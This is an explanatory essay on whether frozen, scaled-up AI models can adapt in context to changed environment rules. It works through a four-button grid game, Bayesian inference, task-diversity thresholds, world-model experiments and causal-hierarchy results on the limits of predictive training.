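# Can scaled-up representation learning alone cope when the rules of an environment change?

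## What would it mean for an AI system to move beyond anticipation?

Most AI systems now in use do nearly all of their learning before release. A developer trains a model on a very large amount of text, images or recorded actions, then stops the training and deploys the model in situations that the training data did not contain. The model can cope with many of these because they share enough structure with the data. Anticipation means using structure learned in training to handle a new situation.

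Anticipation may fail when the rules of an environment change, so that an action no longer has the effect it used to. A forecasting model that learned electricity prices in a market of gas and coal plants may have to work in a market full of wind farms. A software update may change what a program's buttons do. Researchers disagree about the extent to which more training of the same kind will help. Some expect that a large enough model, trained on varied enough data, will either have seen a similar change in training or have learned how to work out the new rules. Others expect that it will also need to keep learning after release, run deliberate experiments, or use an explicit model of the rules that it can discard when the evidence contradicts it.

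### What a model learns and what stays fixed

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, programs that pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong, and the network gradually learns to encode its inputs in a form that helps with the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an image model in which the early layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Nobody writes these features by hand. A model's representation is the internal encoding that it learns and then uses to make predictions and choices.

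Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives one part of its data and learns to predict another, such as the next word of a sentence or the next frame of a video. It works through billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Scaling means increasing the model size, data and computation while keeping the training method the same. After pretraining, developers refine the model in a stage called post-training. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

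After training, the developer usually releases the model with frozen weights, meaning its parameters don't change as it answers questions. Its behaviour can still change, because behaviour also depends on the input. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a simple case. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, an early language model would continue the pattern. In effect, it did a linear regression on figures it had never seen, though not a very good one. This is in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour caused by information in the model's input while the weights stay fixed.

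### One game and five kinds of change

A small game can illustrate what can change. A piece stands on a grid with some walls. Four buttons move it one square up, down, left or right, unless a wall blocks it. The player wins by moving the piece to a marked square.

The game's dynamics are the rules by which its state and an action determine what happens next. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, write them as

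s′ ~ p_θ( · | s, a)

where s is the present state (the positions of the piece and the walls), a is the action (the button), s′ is the state that follows, and θ stands for whichever setting of the rules is in force. The sign ~ allows for chance in the outcome. A world model is a learned or written model that predicts what an action will do. The one that Yan and colleagues train sees a picture of the current state, a proposed action, and a batch of records from the environment at hand, each consisting of a picture before, an action and a picture after. Its own weights are a separate quantity, φ. With φ frozen, anything the model finds out about a new θ has to come from those records.

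Suppose a system has trained on many versions of the four-button game and now plays one it has not seen. The new version can differ from the old ones in five ways.

1. New layouts under the same rules. The walls and the marked square are in new places. The buttons do what they always did.
2. A changed parameter. Each press moves the piece three squares, where training had only one or two. The rule keeps its form and has a new number in it.
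3. A new combination of known rules. Some training games had rotated controls, so that the "up" button moved the piece right, the "right" button moved it down, and so on round. In others the piece bounced back off walls. The new game has both at once, which no training game did.
4. A rule of a new kind. What a button does now depends on which button the player pressed before it. In every training game the effect depended only on the button and the state of the board.
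5. A changed goal. The buttons work as before, but the player wins by visiting every open square and loses by touching the marked one.

New layouts change which inputs occur but not p_θ. A changed parameter or a new combination gives θ a value that training did not include. With a new kind of rule, no value of the old θ can describe the game, because the formula omits something that matters. These last three changes are structural, meaning they alter the rules that link states, actions and outcomes. A changed goal is a borderline case. A good world model would remain accurate, since every press still has the effect it predicts, but the plan that used to win now loses, and a player who hasn't been told may have only a missing reward as evidence of the change.

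Published experiments differ in which of these they test. Yan and colleagues use grid worlds similar to the four-button game, one of them with rotated controls and bouncing collisions. They test on unseen combinations of familiar mechanisms and, in separate studies, on unseen parameter values. Success on these tests is good evidence about new combinations and parameter values, but little evidence about new kinds of rule. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. In what they call a novel game, the rules, mechanics, object properties or objectives are hidden at first or change during play, and the player has to infer them by acting. One of their examples is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Unseen levels and altered parameters do not make a game novel in this sense. They criticise many older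 tests of generalisation for varying the starting position or the look of a game, or slightly changing its physics, while keeping the underlying rules and objective constant.

Any such list is hard to apply because a change's place on it depends on what the system was trained on. Rotated controls are a new kind of rule for a system that has only ever had normal ones, but they are routine after practice on thousands of rotated games. If a model's training data include much of the internet, with its game manuals, forums and source code, we may be unable to say with confidence that any mechanic is new to it.

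### Where anticipation ends

Structural revision means replacing an account of how an environment works because the evidence no longer fits it. The four-button game shows how this differs from finding something out.

Suppose the training games used all 24 possible assignments of the four directions to the four buttons. A system that has learned this can identify the assignment in a new game by pressing three of the buttons in open space, since the fourth must have the remaining direction. The system has adapted quickly and from evidence, but this is still anticipation, because the presses only identified which of the 24 assignments applied and did not change its account of what buttons do.

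Now suppose the player presses one button twice from the same square, with other moves in between, and the piece goes up the first time and left the second. None of the 24 assignments fits both results. The player can dismiss the second result as a glitch and carry on, or can make a structural revision by giving up the assumption that a button always moves the piece in the same direction, and then look for what else the button's effect depends on.

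Whether a system is revising its account or only anticipating a change depends on its training. If it had practised on buttons whose effects depend on earlier presses, "depends on the previous press" would be one more blank to fill. Ying and colleagues divide a world model into levels. The bottom level is a model of one particular environment, such as a mental map of New York City. Above it are more abstract principles, such as everyday physics, that still hold in another city and limit what the new map could look like. Someone who redraws the map for a new city revises the map but applies the same physics. A claim that a system has revised its account therefore needs to specify the level.

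Recombination makes anticipation even harder to distinguish from discovery. Ten rules that can each be on or off make 1,024 different games. A system that had learned each rule separately, and had also learned how rules interact, might play nearly all of those games well without having seen them. The company Elysium Intellect contrasts anticipation with discovery in its March 2026 essay *Why Intelligence Cannot Rely Only on What It Learned Before*, but writes that "the boundary is not sharp" when a model solves an unfamiliar problem by combining familiar parts.

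The company's argument for going beyond anticipation starts from evolution. Organisms live in changing surroundings, so no intelligence can have everything it will need in advance. The company grants that large trained models produce new solutions, but their weights don't change afterwards, so they have to construct the solution again when the problem recurs. It then distinguishes finding a solution within a framework from discovering that the framework is wrong. Physicists and engineers solved problems with Newton's laws for centuries, but explaining the small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit required Einstein's different account of space, time and gravity.

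There are two separate complaints here. One is that trained models do not revise their account of the world, and the other is that they do not keep what they find. A model could revise its account thoroughly during one conversation and lose the revisions when the conversation ends. A forecasting program could update its weights every hour for years without ever changing the form of its equations. Mercury is also a very demanding standard, which hardly anyone has met, whereas most people could probably work out a button with a memory in a few minutes. The company does concede that rich anticipation may be a precondition for discovery. This weakens the contrast, and it seems right, because only a player with a definite expectation about the button will notice when it does something else.

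Elysium Intellect has a commercial interest in the answer. On its website, the company offers continuously learning systems as an alternative to large trained models, states that it does not use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and lists day-ahead forecasts of European electricity prices as its first product. The essay contains no experiments and ends with an invitation to investors. A companion piece, *When the Rules Move* (2026), gives concrete cases of structural change. Lockdowns in 2020 made decades of data on travel and demand temporarily irrelevant, and the disruption of gas supplies in 2022 altered how energy prices formed across Europe. These cases show that old data can stop being useful, but they do not show whether a model with broad knowledge of epidemics and embargoes, and with the week's news in its input, could have adjusted without retraining.

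In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, and that skill itself is a poor measure of it. A developer can get almost any level of skill at a given game by supplying enough practice or building in enough knowledge. To compare two systems fairly, we need to know how much each knew at the start, how much experience it used, and how different the task was from that experience. If one player of the altered four-button game wins after a dozen presses and another after ten million, Chollet's measure would rate them very differently, even though their final scores may be identical.

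### Two readings of "scaling alone"

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. The early scores explain much of the confusion about scaling. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that OpenAI's language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation.

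Whether scaling alone solved the puzzles depends on what "scaling alone" means. If it means only more predictive pretraining, after which the model works with frozen weights, scaling mostly failed. Even GPT-4.5, a far larger model of the older type, scored only about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%, according to figures from Chollet that The Decoder reported. If it means the whole current recipe, scaling had mostly solved the puzzles by the end of 2024. That recipe combines pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning at the time of use, and a harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do, for instance by letting it keep notes or run programs. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could only speculate about how the model worked. The puzzles also stay fixed while a model solves them.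 By Chollet's account, solving them takes a store of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program, so they come closest to testing new combinations of known rules.

Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from people using the word in either a strict or a loose sense. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, said in 2025 that the "age of scaling" was ending, he mainly meant the strict sense. The Decoder reported that he was referring to putting more data and computation into a neural network, an approach limited by the finite supply of pretraining data. He agreed that scaling continued in reinforcement learning, but no longer expected extra resources to guarantee a leap. Amodei uses the loose sense, and says he has since 2017. He told Patel that only a few things matter: raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the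 length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of conditions that keep the numbers stable. Both predicting text and reaching a goal for reward are such objectives, so he considers it "a red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different in this respect. He thinks both kinds of training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use and retains what it learns, might be unnecessary for most of that, although Anthropic is working on it.

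The strict reading is easy to test, and the work of Yan and colleagues comes close to a pure case of it, but it no longer describes how leading systems improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The loose reading does describe those systems, but it can stretch to fit new methods. If developers add continual learning next year, someone will be able to call the result a success for scaling, which makes the loose reading very hard to refute.

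Clarifying the terms does not settle the whole dispute. Patel put an objection to Amodei that he presented as a paraphrase of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection was that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet, so the need for them suggests that developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide breadth, not to cover every skill. He said that early language models trained on a narrow range of text generalised badly and that training on wider data fixed this, and he expects the same of reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues lean towards Sutton's side because they believe that fast adaptation depends on building and revising a world model. But they allow that a system of massive capacity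 might adapt surprisingly well by generalising patterns across diverse training data, and they regard how close it could come to human speed as an open empirical question.

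## How can a model with fixed weights adapt to new rules?

A model with fixed weights can adapt to new rules in context only if it learned during training to infer rules from records of past events. Training it to predict what happens across many environments can teach it to do this.

### How practice at prediction becomes inference

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a four-step loop. For the four-button game, the loop would run as follows.

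1. Clear the model's memory of the last game.
2. Draw a setting of the rules, θ, at random.
3. Play under θ for a while and record each press and its result.
4. Have the model predict each result from the records before it, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The model does not receive θ as an input. It cannot carry θ over from the last game either, because its memory starts empty and the rules have probably changed. On the first press, it can only predict from how often each result occurs across all games. Later in the game, it can improve its predictions only by using the earlier records. Over many games, the adjustments therefore favour weights that extract from the records whatever helps predict the next result.

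Step 4 usually measures error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Consider all the training games that begin with the same records, C, and then reach the same state s and action a. Their rules differ, so their results differ too. Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the results across all these games. Those frequencies are

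p(s′ | s, a, C) = Σ_θ p_θ(s′ | s, a) · P(θ | C)

Each possible setting of the rules makes its own prediction, and the best forecast is an average of these predictions. The weight on each is its posterior, P(θ | C), meaning the probability of those rules given the records. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(θ | C) ∝ P(θ) · Π_i p_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

Here P(θ) is the prior, how often training used θ. The product is the probability of everything in the records under θ, and the sign ∝ means the posteriors still need rescaling to add up to one.

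Nobody programs either formula into the network. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, described the training as turning a hard problem of probabilistic inference into a regression problem. They called the result amortised inference, in which the heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained network then needs little computation for each new case. Yan and colleagues train their visual world model on this principle. The formula describes the ideal outcome, though, and real training may fall short of it. To reach the ideal, according to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), some setting of the network's weights must be able to produce the ideal predictions, and training must find that setting.

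Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model can learn to infer hidden structure from ordinary documents, even though they are not sorted into games with known rules. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model has to infer that it is reading a biography to predict what comes next. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. If the model is then given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the examples point to the biography concept, which makes "Polish" likely. They proved that with enough examples the prediction becomes as accurate as possible, provided that the training data included the right concept and the examples distinguish it clearly enough from the others.

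They also tested the idea on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Small language models trained on these documents learned to adapt to examples from those five concepts, but failed on examples from five new ones. They also failed when training contained only one concept, which left nothing to infer. Going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81% to 85%, even though both models predicted ordinary documents equally well. This is some evidence that larger models can adapt better even when their prediction error is no lower, but only to concepts covered in training.

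### Four buttons that sometimes misfire

Suppose the normal controls and their three rotations are equally common in training. In the quarter turn, as before, "up" moves the piece right and "right" moves it down. Each press now has its intended effect with probability 0.9 and produces each of the other three moves with probability 0.033.

Each rotation starts with a probability of 0.25. The player presses "up" and the piece moves right. The quarter turn gives that result a probability of 0.9 and each other rotation gives it 0.033, so the posterior of the quarter turn is

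0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.033) = 0.90

A second press with a consistent result raises the probability to 0.996. Any button will do, because a rotation determines what all four buttons do. After just the first press, an ideal model gives a probability of 0.81 to "right" moving the piece down, although nobody has pressed "right" in this game.

Now suppose that the new game swaps up and down but leaves left and right alone. This produces a mirror image of the normal controls, which no rotation can match. Presses of "up" and "down" fit the half turn, while presses of "left" and "right" fit the normal controls. After one press of each button, each with its usual result in the new game, the model splits nearly all of its probability equally between these two rotations. It then gives "left" a 0.47 probability of moving the piece left and the same probability of moving it right. The correct probability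 of moving left is 0.90.

More evidence of the same kind does not help, because the swap had a prior of zero and its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the evidence becomes uneven, the prediction gets worse for half the buttons. One extra press of "up" favours the half turn by 27 to 1, and the probability that "left" moves the piece left drops to 0.06. The model would then be confident in a wrong rotation, and a couple of presses of "left" would make it confident in the other one, which is also wrong.

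This calculation depends on the buttons sometimes misfiring. If they were perfectly reliable, no training game could contain both an "up" that moves the piece down and a "left" that moves it left, so the training loss would not constrain what the model predicts after such records. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) makes this point about networks that train on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. When such a network is given records that training could not have produced, its predictions depend on the built-in tendencies of its architecture. Those tendencies may help, but training does not guarantee that they will.

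Someone could also avoid the failure without new training by keeping two separate contexts, one with only the vertical presses and the other with only the horizontal ones. The frozen model would identify the half turn from the first and normal controls from the second, and would predict every button correctly. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses cases like this, in which a task has zero probability under the training data but a plan breaks it into subtasks that the data did cover. Finding the plan is the hard part, because someone or something has to notice that the two axes follow different rules, and averaging over rotations does not reveal this.

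Training on more varied games removes the problem. If the training games use all 24 button assignments, the swap is one of the possibilities, and its posterior probability is 0.99 after one press of each button. The table compares ideal predictors for the two kinds of training.

| Situation | Prediction | Trained on 4 rotations | Trained on all 24 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn, after one press of "up" | "Right" moves the piece down | 0.81 | 0.31 |
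| Up and down swapped, after one press of each button | "Left" moves the piece left | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the model with broader training needs more presses to adapt. A model trained only on rotations can infer what all four buttons do from one press, whereas one trained on arbitrary assignments has to test them nearly one by one. But the broader model can also handle the swap, because its training prepared it for the change at a more general level. It learned that each button has its own direction, while the narrower model learned that the controls rotate.

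Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, ran a larger version of this test on real networks, with 20 symbols instead of four buttons and no misfires. Each sequence used a new random one-to-one mapping from inputs to outputs. The network was given some of the pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. The correct prediction was to spread probability evenly over the unused outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings, far too many to memorise. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 2.67 million weights came within 0.003 bits of the correct uncertainty on 2,000 new mappings. A network of about the same size without attention, the transformer's mechanism for looking up relevant parts of the input, was off by 1.85 bits. So even a very small network can learn the ideal procedure almost exactly if its architecture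 suits the task and its training rules are drawn freely from all the possible ones.

### How many rule sets does training need?

Training can include all 24 button assignments, but no dataset can list every rule that an environment might have. A developer therefore needs to know whether a model trained on some of the rules will learn a procedure that works for the rest. Taken literally, the formula implies that it won't. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) states that if training contains a fixed list of tasks, the best strategy for the training objective is to treat every new context as evidence of one task on the list. A model handles new tasks only if its training leaves it short of that optimum in a way that helps with them.

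Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that this can happen. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y, where y was the weighted sum w·x plus some noise, and had to predict the output for each new input. They varied the number of different w's used in training, up to about a million, while keeping the total number of training sequences the same. They compared the model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages over the w's used in training, as in the formula above. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any w.

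When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the model matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same tasks made it worse at new tasks below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but better above it, even though the model was missing solutions with a lower training loss. The threshold was small compared with the space of possible tasks, and it only doubled with each step from 8 to 16 to 32 dimensions, while the volume of that space grows exponentially.

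Scaling may well improve a model's adaptation to known rules while raising the variety of data it needs to adapt to new ones. In these experiments, more data helped with new tasks only if it contained enough different tasks. A smaller model needed far fewer, with a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, so over this range extra capacity made it easier to memorise the list of training tasks and harder to learn the general method. Xie and colleagues found that larger models adapt better, but they measured this on concepts from the training family. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them, so nobody can tell which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

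They called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best average over the training list. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains it in Bayesian terms. Both predictors are Bayesian but have different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks in the training list, while the general predictor's covers the whole distribution they came from. In their account, how much a model relies on each strategy depends on how well the strategy explains the training data and how complex it is. Memorising always fits the data better, but its complexity grows with the length of the list. The general predictor is simpler, so the model can rely on it more early in training. As training continues, the general predictor's extra errors accumulate and memorising may take over. A model of this trade-off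 with three adjustable parameters predicted the outputs of real transformers almost perfectly across three kinds of task.

A network can therefore learn the general method and later lose it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured this with random sequences of ten symbols, in which a hidden table gives the probability of each next symbol from the current one. With fewer than about 94 tables in training, the network memorised them. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned to predict sequences from new tables, then switched to memorising with enough training. Above that, it apparently keeps the general method indefinitely. The lower threshold depended on how quickly the network learned each solution. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the general method, and rose tenfold when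 they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the table in use.

Two theoretical papers reproduce parts of this pattern in models simple enough to solve mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution appears first when diversity is above a threshold, and it lasts longer as diversity grows. The fall and later rise in error can also occur in a model that doesn't learn its own features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* reports that in kernel regression, which uses features fixed in advance, error on new tasks falls close to the general solution's as the training sample grows, then climbs towards the memorising solution's. Learning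 better representations may help with adaptation, but at least in this simple problem, adaptation is possible without it.

The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also uses linear functions, but draws the training tasks from a limited range of directions. The range is measured as an angle, with 180° covering every direction. When the range was below about 120°, the model handled new tasks from inside it and failed on tasks outside it. Above about 120°, the model handled all directions equally well, including those left out of training. A million rotated button games with different walls would still contain no mirror image, but a broad enough sample of the 24 assignments might teach a network to expect any of them.

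### Recognising an environment and learning one

Regression tasks are far simpler than environments in which actions have consequences. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to world models and distinguished two ways records can improve predictions. In environment recognition, the model has stored the dynamics of each training environment in its weights and uses the records to identify the current one. In environment learning, it builds its predictions from the records themselves, by tracking what followed each action in each state.

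They derived upper bounds on the error of each method in a new environment after T records:

recognition: error ≤ a term that shrinks as 1/√T + the distance to the closest training environment

learning: error ≤ √(2·|O|·|S|·|A|·log(4|O|/δ)) / √T

Here |S|, |A| and |O| are the numbers of states, actions and possible observations, and the second bound holds with probability 1 − δ. More records eventually remove all of learning's error, but some of recognition's error remains if the new environment matches nothing in training. The swapped controls are an example, since every rotation is wrong about at least two buttons.

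Their first experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with different values for gravity, the two masses and the pole's length. The models trained on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 versions, with roughly similar amounts of total data. The model trained on four versions predicted well in those four and much worse in new ones, as recognition would imply. A copy of it saved before training finished did considerably better in new versions. Training on 8,000 versions from a wide range of values gave the best results in new versions. Training on 8,000 versions from a narrow range or 16 from the wide range gave much worse results, which agrees with the regression results on number and range. The broadly trained model needed more than ten steps of context to predict better than the one trained on four, much as the model trained on 24 button assignments needs more presses.

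In a second experiment, a model predicted the next camera image while moving through randomly generated mazes. Each training set had 320 million frames. The table shows the quality of the predicted images in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

| Training data | Known mazes, 1 step of context | Known mazes, 10,000 steps | New mazes, 1 step | New mazes, 10,000 steps |
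|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 18.54 | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 16.80 | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 18.57 | 20.48 | 18.45 | 20.31 |

The model trained on long recordings from 32,000 mazes did almost as well in new mazes as in known ones once it had enough context. The model trained on 128 mazes did slightly better than that one in known mazes but much worse in new ones. Shortening the recordings from 10,000 steps to 100 removed most of the benefit of the extra mazes, because the model had never had to use a long history. When Wang and colleagues shuffled some of the images in the context, performance fell more for the model trained on 32,000 mazes than for the one trained on 128, which suggests that the model trained on more mazes relied more on the context and less on what its weights had stored.

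Gibson and colleagues found a similar division inside their networks. One circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came after them, which amounts to learning the table from the sequence. Another condenses the whole sequence into a summary that identifies a known table, and later layers retrieve that table from the weights. When the researchers inserted the summary from one sequence while the network was processing another, the network predicted according to the first sequence's table. So the two methods rely on different mechanisms, at least in small networks.

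These experiments show learning of an environment only in a limited sense, because the cart experiment changed parameters and the mazes changed mainly in layout and appearance, so neither tested a new kind of rule. Learning that assumes nothing in advance is also very slow. On a five-by-five board with four buttons, a table with no built-in assumptions needs at least 100 presses, one for each button on each square. The learning bound applies only after about 360,000 presses (at 95% confidence), although real performance could be far better than this worst case. A model trained on all 24 assignments needs only three or four presses, because it learned in training that a button does the same thing on every square.

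### What happens when the context ends

Language models can pick up a pattern from their context and still fail to act on it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings defined only in the input. Openly available models often encoded these meanings internally but struggled to use them to predict the next word or to do a task that required modeling a small new world. The best commercial reasoning models of early 2026 were also unreliable on the second task. A network that encodes the correct posterior may therefore still predict poorly, and good play is even less assured.

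Even ideal in-context adaptation is lost when the context is cleared, because it exists only in the values the network computes from its current input. If a model has raised its probability for the quarter turn to 0.996, that probability returns to 0.25 when the game resumes the next day with an empty context.

A model with fixed weights also keeps the same prior. Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt them by placing an optimised prefix before the flips. This worked when the target was a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. It failed when the probability was 0.2 for half the target coins and 0.8 for the other half, though retraining the weights could succeed. A prefix acts as evidence about the current coin, and enough evidence points to one bias, but it cannot establish that only two kinds of coin exist. Similarly,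 even if 90 of a model's last 100 games used the quarter turn, the model would still start the next game with all four rotations equally likely if its context were empty.

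## Are there changes that no amount of predictive training can prepare for?

Training on all 24 button assignments fixed the failure on swapped controls, and broader data might fix other failures in the same way. But there are several formal arguments that some failures would remain no matter how much predictive training a model had. Each argument depends on assumptions about the data, the model or the environment, so its conclusion may not hold for a system that violates them.

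### Seeing and doing

Suppose a version of the grid game has a lamp and a gate. A model trains on still pictures of the game, taken while nobody touches the lamp or the gate. The lamp is on in half of the pictures, and the gate is open in half. In 90% of the pictures, either the lamp is on and the gate is open, or the lamp is off and the gate is shut.

At least two mechanisms could produce these pictures. Either the lamp comes on at random and drives the gate, or the gate opens at random and drives the lamp, with the driven object following the other 90% of the time. Both mechanisms give a probability of 0.45 to "on and open", 0.45 to "off and shut" and 0.05 to each mismatch. Any collection of pictures is therefore equally probable under both, so no number of additional pictures would help to choose between them, and their predictions differ only when somebody intervenes.

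| Question | If the lamp drives the gate | If the gate drives the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the gate open in pictures with the lamp on? | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| How often is the gate open in pictures with the lamp off? | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| How often is the gate open after a player switches the lamp on? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| How often is the lamp on after a player forces the gate open? | 0.50 | 0.90 |

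The usual notation for the third row is P(open | do(lamp on)), where "do" means that someone sets the lamp from outside and overrides whatever normally controls it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three layers: seeing (what does X tell me about Y?), doing (what happens to Y if I set X?) and imagining (what would Y have been if X had been different?). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from a lower layer almost never determine the answers to questions in a higher one, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. They describe a mechanism as a set of equations, each of which gives one variable in terms of others and of outside chance. For almost any such set, a different set agrees with it on everything at the lower layer but disagrees at the higher one. "Almost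 any" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible mechanisms, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains. For the step from seeing to doing, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the stronger claim that there are no exceptions without added assumptions.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which the missing information, measured in bits, grows with the square of the problem's size, even with infinite observational data. Missing information can also reverse which decision is best. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Only 25% would survive if a health official gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors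 mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have, so most of the patients who take it would do well anyway.

Training data can, however, include actions and their results as well as still pictures. Game recordings contain button presses, and the internet contains clinical trials, bug reports and recipes, in which people did something and wrote down what happened. A system that can act can also run its own experiments. If a player switches the lamp on ten times and the gate opens on nine of them, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the lamp controls the gate. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning in the "doing" layer.

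This reply succeeds against the theorem as stated, but the drug example exposes a problem. Those records did include actions, the doctors' prescriptions, but they were misleading because the doctors were reacting to a symptom that also predicted survival. Logs of skilled players or programmers have the same weakness whenever they omit what the person was reacting to. If the medical records include the symptom, and the analyst knows that the doctors reacted to nothing else relevant, comparing patients within each symptom group gives the correct 25% and 40%. So records of actions can be enough, provided that the actions were random or the records include what prompted them.

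A change of rules adds another difficulty, because interventions recorded under the old rules are evidence about the old mechanism. Thousands of recordings of people switching a lamp on and off would teach a model that the lamp controls the gate. If someone then rewires the gate, the model needs either new evidence or training on games in which people rewired things.

### What robustness requires

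In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know if it continues to do well after many different changes. They measured its performance by regret, the shortfall in its average score compared with the best possible policy. The changes were local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by fixing its value, shifting it or flipping it. The agent knew which change had happened but could not practise afterwards.

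They proved that if an agent has zero regret under all mixtures of such interventions, then in almost all decision tasks its choices are enough to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects its score. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices yield an approximate model, whose errors shrink roughly in proportion to the regret.

The lamp and the gate illustrate how the proof works. An agent bets on whether the gate is open, without seeing it or the lamp, and wins a point if it is right. An experimenter announces that she will hold the lamp on with probability p and otherwise hold the gate shut. Let q be the probability that the gate is open when she holds the lamp on. The gate is then open with probability pq, and the best bet changes from "shut" to "open" when pq passes 0.5. If the agent changes its bet at p = 0.56, then q must be about 0.9, which means that the lamp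 drives the gate. If "open" never becomes the better bet before p = 1, q is at most 0.5. The experimenter can work out one causal quantity after another by varying the mixture and noting where the agent changes its bet. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 points might switch slightly early or late, which would leave an uncertainty of about 5% in q.

The theorem shows that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, but it doesn't show that training will make an agent robust. Richens and Everitt think that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, since it can't generalise without one. But they say this incentive is not sufficient, because an agent cannot learn a model that its training data do not determine. An agent trained on the still pictures would have no basis for choosing between the two mechanisms, however many parameters it had and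 however strong its incentive to get the bet right. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current methods and data are sufficient.

In this result, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. The agent might have no separate component recognisable as a model, and an ordinary neural network would satisfy the theorem if it behaved well enough. The result is therefore weaker support for building explicit causal models into AI systems than people sometimes take it to be.

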